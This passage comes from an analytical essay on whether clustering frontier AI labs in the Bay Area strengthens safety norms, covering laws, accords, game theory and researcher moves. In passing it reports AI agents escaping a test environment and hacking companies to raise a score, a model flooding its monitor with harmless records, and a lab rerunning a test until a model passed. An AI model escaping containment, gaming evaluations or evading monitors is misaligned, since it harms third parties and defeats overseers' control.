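Unlike Zollman's researchers, the labs also have a commercial interest in the answer. Rosenstock and colleagues point to other simulations by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, in which some participants only want to win others over to their own view. Better-connected groups did better in those simulations. If a lab is inclined to exaggerate how well its favourite test works, other researchers need more contact with each other to find out.

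Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than cutting connections between researchers. Some researchers can keep testing an unpopular option, or the whole group can insist on more data before it gives up on anything. In an early version of their paper, they called cutting connections "a robustly poor recommendation", but in the published article they say only that their results should make people worry less about the problem. The labs in the example above don't need to move apart, as long as at least one team will keep testing after two bad results.

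Such a team may be hard to find if its members care what their neighbours think. Zollman's researchers respond only to evidence, but *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) examined models in which researchers also want to do what their contacts do. This desire generally made them less likely to choose the better option, though it helped in some networks. The case for concentration relies on researchers being embarrassed to lack a test that their friends all run, but the same embarrassment could stop them from telling those friends that the test is no good.

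*Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes a study that found a similar pattern among real scientists. The study looked at biomedical claims about how drugs affect genes, and treated everyone who had published on a given claim as a community. Communities in which a few scientists had collaborated on several of the papers were more likely to rely on the same earlier literature and use the same methods, and their claims were less likely to replicate. The agreement among their papers was weaker evidence than it looked because the experiments weren't independent.

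The same work mentions an experiment in which people estimated a quantity. Contact made their answers more alike in every group, but it moved them towards the truth when influence was spread evenly and away from it when influence was concentrated in a few people. That suggests a cluster in which every lab follows one or two admired safety teams is riskier than one in which all the labs talk on equal terms. Neither piece of evidence concerns distance, however, and a few famous researchers can dominate a field from anywhere if everyone reads their papers.

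### Warnings about the Bay Area

People have worried about groupthink in Bay Area AI since before ChatGPT came out. Brookings (2021) ranked American metropolitan areas by their AI research and business activity, and put the Bay Area alone in the top tier. The region then accounted for about a quarter of American AI conference papers, patents and companies. Mark Muro, who co-wrote the report, told WIRED that so much activity in one region risked "losing diversity, and getting groupthink in the algorithmic economy".

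Those figures measure where AI work happened, not whether the people doing it agreed. Muro inferred groupthink from the concentration. By 2025 he was more hopeful about the country as a whole, and told Route Fifty that there was "quite legitimate diffusion" of the elements of success to other places. But he was talking about AI in general, which is far less concentrated than frontier labs are.

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, an online forum post, applies this argument to safety researchers. It warns that gathering too many of them in a few cities leads to groupthink and discourages new ideas. As evidence, it says that the British and Bay Area safety communities have different identities and priorities, and that debate between them has improved the work of both. It doesn't specify the differences, so readers can't easily check the claim. If the claim is right, two centres in regular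 contact may already provide some of the variety critics want, and the table above suggests that the second independent method helps a lot.

The post also concedes that moving people away from the main hubs could do more harm than good, because researchers gain so much from being near each other.

Bay Area residents think about AI differently from other Californians, according to a statewide survey that the research institute Carnegie California carried out in summer 2025. *The Bay Area Stands Alone on AI* (Klaus and Baldassare, 2025) reports that employed people in the Bay Area were more likely than those in Los Angeles to use AI daily at work and to think it had made them more productive. Bay Area residents were also less likely than other Californians to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

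Bay Area residents were also more worried than others about several of AI's risks, including bias, harmful content and false answers. Klaus and Baldassare think that using AI more has made people there more aware of what can go wrong. These worries are a reason to doubt that the survey shows the kind of local optimism a critic might blame for blind spots. Opinion within the region was also divided, with only 40% taking the optimistic view that AI can help produce good policy. The survey covered ordinary residents, of whom lab employees are a small fraction, and an average difference between regions doesn't show that people within a region think alike.

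### A blind spot described from inside

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 to late summer 2026 and led a team that built research infrastructure. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that the company has gone astray because its staff sincerely believe it is more likely than its rivals to do good. In Zarkesh's view, this belief gives them an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to do so.

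Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's strategy has drifted for this reason. At first the company was unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Along the way it dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions.

The letter also explains why such a belief is hard to give up. Anthropic justifies its own speed partly by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead, and that justification weakens as its staff think better of OpenAI. People who see themselves as altruists also find it painful to consider that their work might be harmful. When colleagues share the same biases, Zarkesh writes, "those biases become particularly hard to recognize".

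This is one person's account, which Zarkesh wrote after deciding to leave, and it includes evidence on the other side. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, such as letting outside evaluators work inside the company and delaying its next large training run, and staff who cared only about staying ahead would have done neither.

The belief could also be correct. In June 2026 Anthropic argued, as Dawn reported, that a pause by one lab would change who the front-runner was but achieve much less than a pause agreed to by several labs. It warned that the result could be less safe overall if less cautious companies carried on. A view that everyone in a building holds isn't a blind spot if it is true, but Zarkesh describes the people inside as badly placed to find out whether it is.

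The letter fits neither side of the argument about geography well. It describes like-minded people within a single company, and Anthropic's staff evidently kept their low opinion of OpenAI despite working near its staff. Zarkesh had doubts before leaving Anthropic, and they grew during hundreds of later conversations with outsiders, including employees of other labs. That suggests Anthropic's employees had too little contact with their rivals. Zarkesh adds that few people leave Anthropic, so few get that outside view.

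Other labs seem to have held much the same belief, each with a different rival in mind. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox*, a commentary from September 2026, argues that Anthropic's founders wanted to stop OpenAI from winning, just as OpenAI's had wanted to stop DeepMind. At most one lab can be the most careful, so if the staff of several labs each think theirs is, most of them are wrong. But the distrust between OpenAI and DeepMind came from competing to build the same thing. It can't have come from being neighbours, because DeepMind was in London, more than 5,000 miles from OpenAI.

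## The case that rules and competition matter more than location

Competition can shape labs' safety practices as well as their distrust of each other. On the third view, where a lab's staff live and socialize has little to do with whether it takes a costly precaution. The lab takes the precaution when a law, a customer, an investor or an agreement with rivals gives it a reason to, and drops it when rivals gain by doing without. A bank that refuses to buy untested models gives a lab in Hangzhou as much reason to run the monitoring test as it gives one in San Francisco. If a competitor is about to release a better model untested, both labs have the same reason to skip the test.

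### What the rules require, and of whom

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a frontier safety framework, follow it and review it every year. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks and what they found. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use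 of their models.

SB 53 leaves labs to choose their own tests. A framework has to cover the risk of a model evading oversight, which the monitoring test checks for, but a lab could meet that duty with an easier test. The law has more force once a lab has made a promise. Take the rival that copied its neighbour's policy and then reran the test with an easier setup until the model passed. If its published framework ruled that out, California's attorney general could now seek up to $1 million per violation, whether or not anyone at the lab objected. But $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to have these duties.

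The law also did not cover the hack that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the definition generally requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, unless a model deceived its own developer. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November his office announced next steps towards mandatory standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

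New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Lawmakers amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53, and it now requires almost the same frameworks and reports. The law firm MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the remaining differences, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The Act covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a lab with no office there can still come under it. SB 53 isn't expressly limited to Californian companies either, and MoFo thinks it may apply to developers elsewhere.

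Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The federal government could challenge all three state laws. In December 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to contest state AI laws they considered too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override such laws.

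The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation, mitigation and reporting from providers of the riskiest general-purpose models, as Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining these companies in August 2026.

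The Bay Area labs responded differently to the European code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta may have had good legal reasons, but whatever its neighbours thought of the refusal did not change its decision.

The newest agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to assess it, and set up an independent board committee to oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

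The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Some of the companies were already taking, or had promised to take, some of these steps (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In early December the six companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But they set no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

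| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What brings a company or person under it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: frameworks and reports | In force | Size of training run and revenue; no express limit to Californian companies |
| SB 53: protection for whistleblowers | In force | Doing safety work for a frontier developer, probably in California |
| RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York |
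| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Offering a model in the EU |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Signing it |
| White House accord | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December | Signing it |

Only the whistleblower rules clearly depend on where someone works. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the attorney general about a catastrophic danger they have good reason to believe exists. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The law doesn't specify where they must work, but California courts usually presume that state employment law covers work done in the state. A safety researcher in San Francisco can probably rely on SB 53, while a colleague in London would probably have to rely on British law. The RAISE Act has no such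 protection. Safety norms depend on people who object when their lab falls short, so whistleblower protection is one way an office's location could affect how well a norm holds.

### Cooperation at a distance

Labs also cooperate without a government's help. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March that year it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one member found a model that flooded its monitor with harmless records, it could warn the others under this agreement. Felstead notes that very few details of how the sharing works are public, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings members send or whether anyone acts on them.

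Companies don't seem to need to be near each other to join the forum. Amazon and Microsoft, both members, have their headquarters in the Seattle area, almost 700 miles from San Francisco, while xAI is in the Bay Area and was not a member.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. Each relaxed some of the safeguards around its own models that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic looked at behaviour such as flattery, helping with misuse and undermining oversight. OpenAI tested, among other things, whether Claude models followed the right instructions and whether they made up facts. Both companies published their findings, including some that were unflattering to the other. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did, and OpenAI reported that Claude models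 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for made-up facts.

Felstead lists this kind of cross-testing as one way to catch blind spots unique to one lab. A second method would add less here if OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods are similar, which is plausible because former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

The two companies could test each other's models over the internet, so they did not need to be near each other, though their shared history may have made the exchange easier to arrange. The models were already on sale, so neither had to delay a launch while the other looked for faults, and agreeing to delay the next model would be much harder.

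### Why no lab wants to wait alone

Suppose two labs each have a new model almost ready. Each can wait a few months to test it properly or release it now. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for them, with lab A's first.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases now** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The two labs face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather wait together, which gives them 3 each, than release together, which gives them 2 each. But if B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. A is better off releasing whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so both release.

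Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied this idea to the debate of July 2026. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, arguing that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Many of the signatories worked within a few miles of each other, but they asked Washington to support an international framework.

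A penalty for releasing early can change the labs' choice. If it lowers a lab's payoff by 1.5, the lab gets 2.5 instead of 4 when the other waits, and 0.5 instead of 2 when the other releases, so waiting is better in both cases. But the American rules described above don't impose such a penalty. SB 53 punishes a lab for breaking its own framework, which might allow a quick release, and the accord has no legal penalty. So even if rules could slow a lab down more than its neighbours could, the existing ones do so only weakly.

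An agreement among neighbouring labs would also leave out some important rivals. American labs and officials fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, according to Axios. Even if every lab in San Francisco agreed to delay its models, DeepSeek in Hangzhou could still release its own. Rugaber and colleagues reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but this is much less than an agreement on when to release models.

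Contrary to the table, labs do sometimes slow down alone. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its model training after the July incident, and in late September it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. A lab may judge that another public failure would harm it more than a short delay would. Yet OpenAI executives had also dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacks, according to a New York Times report that Basu (2026) describes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Because those warnings came from inside the company, distance can't explain why they had no effect.

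### What closeness can still add

Trust alone doesn't solve a prisoner's dilemma, since A gains by releasing even if it is certain that B will wait. Trust does help if the labs care enough about the danger to change their payoffs. Suppose A's leaders come to think that releasing first is worth only 2, the same as releasing together. A now gets 2 if it releases, whatever B does. If A waits, it gets 3 if B waits too and 1 if B releases. A should therefore wait if it thinks B is more likely than not to wait.

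In that situation, the outcome depends on what A and B believe about each other. For both to wait, each has to want to, know that the other wants to, and know that the other knows it. People who meet often may find this easier to establish than people who only read each other's statements. Felstead also argues that working together on safety can reduce hostility between labs, and cites a 2013 model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which hostility can make a disaster more likely.

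Closeness could also help labs keep an agreement, even with the original numbers, if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each round has a probability δ of being followed by another, and that if one lab breaks the agreement, both release early from then on. If both labs always wait, each gets an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). A lab that breaks the agreement gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Waiting is better if δ is above 0.5. If the breach stays secret for one extra round, the lab gets 4 twice, and waiting is better only if δ is above about 0.71. Agreements are therefore easier to sustain when labs discover breaches quickly.

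A secret training run is harder to spot than a public model release, and friends at a neighbouring lab might hear about it first. Outside auditors could detect such runs from anywhere, and more reliably, if the labs gave them enough access. Neither kind of detection helps much if a lab thinks that one big lead would settle the race for good, because it then has little reason to worry about later rounds of competition.

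The labs' lawyers may object to such an agreement because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, and an agreement to hold back products can look like a plan to limit supply. Felstead worries that the possibility of an antitrust case discourages labs from working together on safety, even where the law would allow it. In 2024 Anthropic asked for official guidance on what was allowed. Staff at two San Francisco labs might well agree over dinner that both companies should delay a launch, but turning that into a company commitment could get both into legal trouble. Felstead proposes new legislation or clearer guidance from regulators, so even an agreement that grew out of personal trust might need the government's help.

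Another reply is that the labs' location affects the rules themselves, because lawmakers near the labs can draw on more expertise. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, represented San Francisco in the state senate. He expanded the bill using advice from a group of AI experts that Newsom had convened, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Two of the group's three leaders worked at Stanford and Berkeley. A California Legislature analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors. This is evidence that local academics helped shape the law, but it doesn't show that lab employees did.

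Other governments can borrow from California's law without having labs nearby. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York then rewrote much of its own law to match. The EU also wrote detailed rules, though most of the labs they affect are headquartered elsewhere. Being close to the labs may also make lawmakers more cautious about regulating them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the tougher bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and a California Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor".

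Informal practice and law can also build on each other. Many of the major AI developers promised safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and California's legislators later wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already voluntarily made such frameworks an industry best practice. The law requires large developers to explain how they take account of "industry-consensus best practices". If most labs adopted the monitoring test, a large developer covered by SB 53 might have to address it in its framework, even if the developer was far from San Francisco and its staff had never met the test's designers.

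## Whether employees carry safety norms when they change labs

A law can lead a lab to adopt the monitoring test even if its staff have never met the test's designers, but hiring one of the designers may be quicker. The case for geographic concentration relies heavily on such hires, since a researcher in San Francisco can change employers without moving house. But a job change does more than give the new employer know-how.

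Suppose a researcher who helped design a safety test leaves lab A for lab B. She can teach B to run the test, as far as her confidentiality obligations allow. This is diffusion, because the practice spreads to a lab that lacked it. Lab A, however, loses someone who would have objected if a manager had skipped the test. If she chose B because its staff already cared about such tests, her move is also an example of sorting, in which like-minded people gather in one place without anyone changing their mind.

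Her former colleagues still know how to run the test after she leaves, so B can gain the know-how without A losing it. But she can argue against skipping the test only in the lab where she works. Suppose managers keep the test only if at least eight researchers would object to dropping it. The table shows what happens when five objectors move from A to B.

| | Objectors at A | Objectors at B | Labs that keep the test |
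|---|---|---|---|
| Even start | 10 | 10 | Both |
| After five move | 5 | 15 | B only |
| Uneven start | 15 | 5 | A only |
| After five move | 10 | 10 | Both |

Moves between labs do harm when objectors leave a lab that has few to spare, and they help when objectors join a lab that has too few, even though nobody's opinion changes in either case.

Clusters should produce more moves of both kinds because other employers are nearby. A safety researcher with no other lab within commuting distance has more reason to stay and argue.

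### What job records show

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a database of about 535 million employment records to trace moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. It counts a job as AI work if its title or description contains any of 213 terms, and maps the moves of people leaving such jobs in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia.

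AI hiring became much more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. Across the three markets, the top tenth of hiring firms increased their share of AI recruits from 55.8% to 73.0%, while the equivalent share for non-AI jobs stayed near 83%. Past hiring also helped firms attract new recruits slightly more in AI. The researchers estimate that an American firm with twice as many past AI hires as a rival would attract about 2.06 times as many new ones, compared with 1.95 times for non-AI jobs.

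Yet the leading firms changed more often in AI than in other work. Li and colleagues defined the core of each market as the top tenth of firms on a score that gives more credit for hiring from firms that are themselves popular. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of core AI firms were still in the core a year later, compared with 90.5% of core firms in other work. If every core firm faced the same odds each year, about a fifth of those in AI would stay in the core for five years straight, compared with about three-fifths of those in other work. If safety researchers move in the same way, a lab that attracts most of them now may not do so for long.

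That is a big assumption, because the study doesn't identify safety staff. It covers only publicly traded companies, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, and it includes no Chinese market. It also groups companies by their parent's headquarters, so a DeepMind researcher in London counts as working for an American firm. Its definition of AI work is broad enough to put Walmart and General Motors among the ten most central American firms. The data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

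Li and colleagues also found that firms whose position in the hiring network improved sharply were later worth about 10% more than similar firms. They suggest that recruits may have brought useful knowledge, or that good prospects may have attracted both recruits and investors. Safety hires are hard to interpret for the same reason. A lab may improve because of the people it hires, or it may hire them because it is already improving.

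Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, tried to measure what companies gain by hiring AI workers from other employers. They used more than 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023, which included about 1.2 million AI workers, and compared the hiring and sales of 3,502 listed companies. They scored each company by how much AI work its recruits' former employers did. For example, a company that hired three-quarters of its AI recruits from a firm with 4% of its staff in AI, and the rest from a firm with 2%, would score 3.5%.

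Companies with higher scores sold more than others with the same staff, materials and capital. The effect was about 0.5%, compared with 2% to 3% in earlier research on ordinary IT workers. But AI workers were about 0.2% of the workforce, a tenth of the IT share, so Wang and colleagues put the effect per worker at two to three times that of IT.

Nearly all the gain came from hiring people who had worked at companies that experimented a lot or had a flat structure, with few levels of management for their size. Wang and colleagues think such companies give staff a wider range of work, which gives those staff more to pass on. The study's measure of flatness is crude and may partly capture size. It divides the number of staff by the number of levels, so a company with 100,000 staff and ten levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 100 staff and two levels scores 50.

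Successful companies might find it easier to recruit from firms that do a lot of AI work. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly states enforce noncompetes, which affect who can move but shouldn't otherwise affect the hiring company's sales. The effect was in the same direction, and it held when they left out Californian companies. So hiring seems to spread AI know-how well beyond Silicon Valley.

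A company has good reason to listen to a new recruit who can raise sales, but nobody may want to run a recruit's safety test if it delays launches. The finding about former employers might still apply to safety. A researcher who worked closely with the people who train and release models probably has more to pass on than one whose lab kept safety in a separate department.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

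Job records don't show what happened inside a lab after someone arrived or left. Looking at particular moves can help show whether a safety practice appeared at the new employer or vanished at the old one.

In the most important move, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues in 2020 and founded Anthropic with them the following year. They left partly because they feared that OpenAI was putting commercial success ahead of safety, according to Fortune (2025).

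Some of Anthropic's methods came with these people. In *Pathways to AGI*, a study of how the leading labs developed, Fletcher and Khan (2026) trace Chris Olah's career from Google Brain to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. His research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, became the foundation of Anthropic's safety methods. But another founder, Jared Kaplan, had worked at OpenAI on scaling laws, which predict how models improve with more data and computing power. That research became the basis of Anthropic's plan for building stronger models. Fletcher and Khan think the new company sped up a race that its founders had partly hoped to slow down.

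The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic had no existing staff to persuade, so their move doesn't show that recruits can change an established lab. OpenAI still had safety researchers after they left, including new hires such as Jan Leike, who later led its superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever. The team studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people.

Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic. He said publicly that safety at OpenAI had not kept pace with its products. Sutskever left at about the same time, and OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team. This is the clearest case of safety work stopping at a lab after its advocates left. But by Leike's account, OpenAI's commitment had weakened before he resigned, so his departure may have been more a result of the decline than a cause of it.

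Leike went to Anthropic to "do basically the same job", according to Fortune (2024). If Anthropic already wanted that work done, his move was mostly sorting, meaning that he joined a lab that shared his norms rather than bringing new ones to it. Fortune suggested that a commitment to safety might become increasingly important in the competition for researchers. A lab that neglected safety would then lose staff, and if its managers minded, they might keep up a safety practice to avoid losing more. Sorting could therefore help a norm survive at the lab people were tempted to leave.

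John Schulman's career shows how hard it is to tell whether a new hire brought a practice to a lab. He was the main architect of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models using people's ratings of their answers. He left OpenAI in August 2024, worked briefly at Anthropic and became chief scientist of a new company, Thinking Machines Lab, in February 2025. Anthropic had already published research using the method in 2022, so he can't have introduced it there.

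### When people move and the practice doesn't

xAI was founded in 2023 by people who included former staff of labs with established safety teams. Igor Babuschkin had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, and Kyle Kosic at OpenAI. Yet Fletcher and Khan found no safety research programme at xAI. They also note that the company released its Grok 4 model in 2025 a month before publishing any assessment of how people might misuse it.

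This suggests that people can work at a lab with safety norms without taking those norms to their next employer. But neither man was known as a safety specialist, so it doesn't show what would have happened if xAI had hired a safety team.

Safety staff have also moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. In December 2025, OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness to oversee its work on severe risks. It had moved a previous head, Aleksander Madry, to a role in AI reasoning in 2024. The company chose Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

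This is the kind of move most likely to spread a norm, because it put someone from Anthropic, which had many safety advocates, into a senior job at OpenAI, which had lost several. But the job existed before he arrived, so the job isn't evidence that he brought a practice with him. Better evidence would be a test that Anthropic already used and OpenAI adopted after hiring him.

People can also bring know-how back to a lab they left. In January 2026 three founding members of Thinking Machines Lab, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI together. Fletcher and Khan suggest several possible reasons, including better offers and OpenAI's greater resources. All three specialised in refining models after their initial training, so OpenAI probably gained technical knowledge, but their return is weak evidence about its safety norms.

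A newcomer's authority may matter more than their previous employer. Paul Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI years ago and later worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He has now joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety and security committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. Someone in that position may be able to hold up a launch, whereas a new member of the safety team might only be able to object to it.

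### Resignations

Some people who resign over safety take their objections to the public rather than to a rival lab. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic quit within about a week of each other in February 2026 and warned publicly about AI's risks.

That July, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving while the company merged its safety and research teams under a new vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Several former OpenAI employees had already gone to Anthropic (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*).

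OpenAI's separate safety leadership disappeared at about the time its leader left, but the reorganisation may have caused the departure rather than resulted from it. The merger could help or harm safety. If good ideas aren't passing between the safety team and the people who build models, putting both under one manager might help. But that manager would also have a product to deliver, and no senior manager would have the sole job of raising safety objections.

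Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who accused the labs in September 2026 of gambling with people's lives, had worked at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry. Anthropic therefore lost an advocate without a rival gaining one. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so there was no obvious safety practice that would lapse when he left.

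Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He said researchers saw the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Moving from one lab to the other didn't get him away from this problem, because the two were competing with each other. His account supports the view that competition matters more than where a lab's staff come from.

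Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But he stayed at the company, so counting departures would miss one of its most outspoken safety advocates.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days and how the heads of frontier labs added to it by calling for a slowdown. A resignation can therefore put pressure on several labs at once, even if the person never works in AI again. This effect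 depends much less on living near the labs than hiring does, because publicity spreads easily over distance.

### Does it matter if safety researchers gather in one lab?

Fletcher and Khan mapped the careers of about 60 prominent people across some 40 organisations and concluded that safety-minded researchers tended to leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new companies, while more commercially minded people stayed or came back. They argue that this concentrates safety skill outside OpenAI, where it will have limited direct effect on OpenAI's models.

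The evidence shows who left more clearly than how much safety skill remained. A map of prominent people omits most of the ordinary staff who run tests, and Scandinaro moved in the opposite direction. OpenAI's researchers can also read what Anthropic publishes, although papers won't give them all the know-how.

Anthropic has also been attracting researchers who don't specialize in safety. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026). Southern (2026), in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, reported that John Jumper, known for the protein-structure model AlphaFold, was leaving Google for Anthropic in June. Some safety researchers may have joined for the same reasons as everyone else, such as money, colleagues or the chance to work on a leading model, so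 their arrival alone doesn't show that they chose Anthropic for its views on safety.

Fletcher and Khan also worry that so many of these people trained at the same places, especially Google Brain and OpenAI. They think the field's safety assumptions come from a single, culturally similar group. If so, employees moving between the same few labs would spread those assumptions further without adding new ones. They count the French lab Mistral as a partial exception, because its founders came from the European research teams of DeepMind and Meta.

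Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, faced the question of concentration personally in November 2025, when he was moving from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, to Anthropic. His new job was to help design the character of its Claude models and the document that describes how they should behave. Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* argues that labs can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as setting an example of how to test for danger and sharing credible evidence of it. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, and that this probably outweighed its part in speeding up the AI race.

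Carlsmith wasn't sure that Anthropic was good for the world overall, but he didn't think his decision depended on that, because a person can do good work inside an organisation that does harm. He thought his skills suited this job especially well, and he wanted direct experience of problems he had been writing about from a distance.

He took seriously the objection that Anthropic already employed too much of the field's safety talent. He listed the risks of groupthink, reluctance to criticise the company and overreliance on one organisation, and accepted that some people might be more useful elsewhere. But he thought he could do his particular job better at Anthropic, and that working among people with similar concerns had benefits. Beyond that, he wrote, he was "mostly just biting the bullet".

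Carlsmith's move also shows that a lab can attract people who share its general outlook but not all its views. He felt better about Anthropic's attitude to safety than about some of its competitors', which suggests sorting. But he believed he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical Anthropic employee. If he was right, his arrival made opinion at the company slightly more varied while adding to its number of safety researchers.

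Carlsmith's choice is easier to defend if practices developed at Anthropic reach other labs through papers, laws or imitation, because a large safety team in one place might then produce better tests for everyone. Fletcher and Khan's worry is stronger if a practice survives only where people inside the lab insist on it. In the example above, an eighth objector at A saves the test, while a fifteenth at B adds nothing. Carlsmith's argument probably applies better to techniques, and Fletcher and Khan's to norms, because a lab can learn about a test by reading, but that doesn't give it employees who will object when the test is skipped.

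### How to tell diffusion from sorting

Suppose labs A and B each have 100 researchers. At A, 40 think a launch should wait for a monitoring test, and at B, 60 do. Ten supporters of waiting then move from A to B, and ten people who don't support it move from B to A, which brings the number of supporters at B to 70. A year later, 76 people at B support waiting.

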